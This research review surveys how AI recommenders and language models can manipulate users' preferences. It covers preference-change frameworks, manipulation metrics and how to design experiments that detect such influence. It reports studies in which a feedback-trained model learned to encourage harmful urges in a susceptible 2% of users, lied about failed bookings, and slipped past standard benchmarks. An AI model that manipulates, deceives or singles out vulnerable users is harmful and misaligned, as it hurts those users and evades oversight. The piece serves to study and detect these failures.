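In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) ask which of a person's changing preferences a system should serve. They model each person as having a mental state that determines how much they value what the system does, and that the system's actions can change. They measure this influence against a baseline in which the system does nothing.

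In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He initially rates seeing one at −100, but seeing it would make him a believer who rates each later one at +100. If the system maximizes the sum of his ratings, each given under the preferences he has at the time, converting him produces a positive total from the third step on. The system should never have started according to his initial preferences, but it should never stop according to his later ones.

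The same numbers could describe a child who dreads piano practice and comes to love it. Most people would object to Bob's conversion but welcome the child's, so even perfect measurements of preferences before and after a shift wouldn't show whether it was manipulation.

Judging a system by its users' initial preferences doesn't always protect those preferences either. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition will push him to become a poet, and he will then hate being one. By doing what he originally wanted, the assistant has reversed his preference.

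Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for such systems and find faults in all of them. Some reward influence that people might object to, and others are so cautious that the system often can't do anything. One of them, used in the 2022 paper, judges outcomes by natural shifts, so it gives a system no credit for helping people improve on what would have happened anyway. Their own most cautious proposal accepts a policy only if every version of the person that the system could produce would like it at least as much as inaction, which in Bob's case rules out everything except inaction.

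A long experiment can at least show whether people are in Bob's position. After six months, the experimenter could let both groups try both feeds and ask which they prefer. If A's users and B's users both choose A, their different histories don't affect the choice much. If each group chooses the feed it has been using, their answers can't settle which policy serves people better, and someone has to decide which preferences should count.

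### Incentive, intent and covertness

On many accounts, even an unwelcome shift is manipulation only if it came about in a certain way. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* organizes these accounts around incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

A system has an *incentive* to influence people if doing so would increase its reward in training. Researchers can look for this incentive in the training setup without experimenting on users.

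*Intent* is harder to establish. Carroll and colleagues say a system has intent when it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behavior affects some objective. If a system shows someone a harmful item during exploration because a random draw selected it, the harm seems accidental and wouldn't count as manipulation under an account that requires intent. An experimenter would measure the same shift whether or not the system had planned it.

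*Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) considers attributing intent to a system based on the aims of its designers or users, the purpose of the product, or, as in negligence law, the system's foreseeable effects. Experiments would matter much more under a foreseeability standard, because a company that has measured a shift and kept the policy that caused it can hardly say the shift was unforeseeable.

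*Covertness* is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to influence them. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires it. When people know about the influence, they call it persuasion if people accept it and coercion if they don't. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, give guilt trips as a counterexample, since the victim may know exactly what is happening. They treat covertness as a useful but sometimes misleading sign of manipulation.

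To test how much a particular shift depends on covertness, the company could tell a random half of each group what their feed promotes and why. If the shift disappeared among the people who were told, the influence probably depended on their not knowing. If it remained, they might have accepted the influence or been unable to resist it, and the company would have to ask them which.

Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* makes a related distinction between *process harm*, which comes from tactics that bypass a person's reasoning, whether or not they work, and *outcome harm*, which comes from a change in belief or behavior that is against the person's interests. The researchers measured both in nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. They gave the model a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy, and in one condition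 also told it to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt.

In the conversations about public policy, 30.3% of the model's responses contained a manipulative tactic when it was instructed to use such tactics, compared with 8.8% when it was given only the goal. The rate at which people changed their beliefs did not differ significantly between the two conditions. The number of manipulative tactics is therefore a poor predictor of belief change, and researchers can't tell from belief change alone which tactics the model used. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act prohibits manipulative techniques only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm, so applying it requires evidence about outcomes as well as tactics.

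These results also depend on the baseline. The control group read information cards that also favored one side. The study therefore measured how much more a persuasive model changed people's minds than the cards did, which may be much less than the model's total influence.

### Two proposed metrics

Some researchers have tried to reduce manipulation to a number. Zhu, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding or Manipulation*, propose two measures and test them on simulated users. They first show each user every item alone and treat the resulting scores as initial preferences. The highest-scoring items are the user's favorites. Their *Manipulation Score* for a recommended list is

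$$M = \exp\left(\max\left\{\frac{F_0 - F}{F_0 + F},\,0\right\} + \max\left\{\frac{C - C_0}{C + C_0},\,0\right\}\right)$$

where $C$ is the list's click rate and $F$ is the share of clicks that go to favorites. $C_0$ and $F_0$ are the same quantities when the items appear in the order of the user's initial preferences. The lowest possible score is 1.

For example, the preference order might get clicks on 10% of items, and 80% of those clicks might go to favorites. If another order gets clicks on 12% of items but only 50% of them go to favorites, it scores $e^{0.23+0.09}$, or about 1.38. This captures the worry that a system can increase clicks by drawing people away from what they like best. In a simulation based on search logs, the ranker that maximized clicks raised the click rate from 19.6% to 23.2%, while the share of clicks going to favorites fell from 84% to 55%. It did this partly by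 putting a mediocre item ahead of the favorite, which made both look better.

But the formula adds its two parts, so a list can score as manipulative just because users click on it more. If a new order raises the click rate from 20% to 30% and the share of clicks going to favorites stays the same, users click on more of their favorites than before. The list still scores 1.22, higher than any of the three standard ranking algorithms in that simulation (1.12 to 1.15).

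The other measure, *Preference Shift*, compares a user's ranked list of favorites at the start with the list after several rounds of recommendations. It runs from 0 for identical lists to 1 for completely different lists. In a simulation based on data from a games company, the recommender that maximized clicks shifted users by 0.77. A recommender that always followed their initial preferences still shifted them by 0.65, so most of the apparent manipulation also occurred under the policy that Zhu and colleagues consider unbiased. The measure also ignores direction, so two policies with the same score could have shifted users in opposite directions. Carroll and colleagues criticize the underlying idea because it treats any significant change in preference as manipulation.

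*An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* (Rystrøm, 2023) applies a different metric, *Barrier-to-Exit*, to real data. Rakova and Chowdhury proposed this metric in 2019 to measure how much effort it takes users to show a recommender that their tastes have changed. The calculation combines a reader's ratings of, say, thrillers into a preference score for each period. It then defines a normal range as the recent average plus or minus two standard deviations. When the score goes above this range and later falls below it, the barrier is the sum of the scores in between. Scores of 6, 5 and 4 on the way down give a barrier of 15, while a single score of 5 gives a barrier of 5.

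Using Amazon book ratings from 1998 to 2018, Rystrøm found that the barrier grew by about 1.8% a year, or 43% over the period, after controlling for how many ratings people gave. This fits the theory that companies gain from making their customers predictable, but the study has no comparison group. Amazon's catalogue, its customers and their reasons for writing reviews all changed over those 20 years, and any of these changes could have made the barrier grow. Ratings are also only a small part of what Amazon's recommender uses. Rystrøm acknowledges that the study's evidence isn't conclusive.

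The metric also leaves out the people who matter most to the theory. It can be calculated only for users who rated many books and whose preference for a category clearly fell, about 51,000 of some 15 million. If Amazon's system had kept some readers from ever leaving a category, they would have no score.

Random assignment alone wouldn't solve this problem, because the readers who left a category under policy A might differ from those who left under policy B. The experimenter would do better to count how many of all the people assigned to each policy changed category within a fixed time.

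### When only a few users shift

An average can also hide serious influence on a small number of people. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model acted as a therapist for users with urges such as drug use or violence. Some users rewarded the model for encouraging them to act on their urges, and the rest rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to recognize them from their background descriptions and encourage them, while behaving properly with nearly everyone else.

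The training method found such a strategy using only the ordinary random variation in the model's answers, some of which earned better ratings. Researchers could use this same randomness to measure influence, but here it also helped the model learn which users to influence.

Standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxic language did not detect the problem. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored the same as the original. Adding safety examples to the training data did little to reduce the behavior, even when they made up 75% of the data. Having another model filter out harmful conversations often helped, but it backfired in a setting where the assistant booked travel. With the filter, the assistant learned to talk people out of booking instead of learning to lie about bookings that had failed.

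This shows that a model can learn to target a susceptible minority, but not that any deployed assistant does. Williams and colleagues simulated the users and set some of them to reward harmful answers. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) provides some evidence that real users also reward such answers. A higher share of their ratings were thumbs-up in conversations with the potential to disempower them, for example by distorting their view of reality, than in conversations in general. Their ratings were also high when they showed signs of having adopted false beliefs, but low when the assistant had actually distorted their value judgments or actions.

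To see how hard such influence is to detect, suppose a policy shifts 2% of users by 10 points on a scale with a standard deviation of 20 and leaves everyone else unchanged. The average moves by only 0.2 points. For an 80% chance of detecting this, an experiment needs

$$n = \frac{2.8^2 \times 2 \times 20^2}{0.2^2} \approx 157{,}000$$

people in each group. If the experimenter knows who is susceptible and studies only them, the shift is 10 points and about 63 people in each group are enough. At a service with 500 million users, 2% is 10 million people, so a shift that looks negligible on average could still be a serious problem.

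More generally, if a fraction $f$ of the people in the experiment are susceptible, each group needs about $63/f^2$ people, so even a crude way of identifying susceptible people helps a lot. A questionnaire that flagged 10% of users, including all the susceptible ones, would raise $f$ from 0.02 to 0.2 and reduce the requirement to about 1,600 flagged people in each group.

Without such information, a larger experiment may not be enough, since a small opposite shift among everyone else could cancel the effect on the average. Comparing the spread of scores in the two groups doesn't help much either. If scores follow a bell curve, the shift in the first example increases their variance by only about 0.5%, and detecting that would take about 1.3 million people in each group.

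The experimenter could instead divide users into 50 equal subgroups and test each one. To avoid false alarms from so many tests, the experimenter would need a stricter threshold for each, which raises the requirement from 63 to about 137 people per subgroup in each arm, or about 6,800 per arm in total. But this works only if one of the subgroups contains the susceptible users. If they are spread evenly, every subgroup has the same 0.2-point average shift as the whole population.

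An assistant can treat susceptible users differently only if something in its input distinguishes them, so its answers can suggest which users to examine. A company could run both versions of the model on messages that users wrote before the experiment, find the users for whom the answers differ most, and compare later outcomes for those users in the two groups. The messages must predate the experiment because each version may affect what people write afterwards. Williams and colleagues similarly recommend inspecting a model's answers to the kinds of conversation it was trained on, which only the developer can do.
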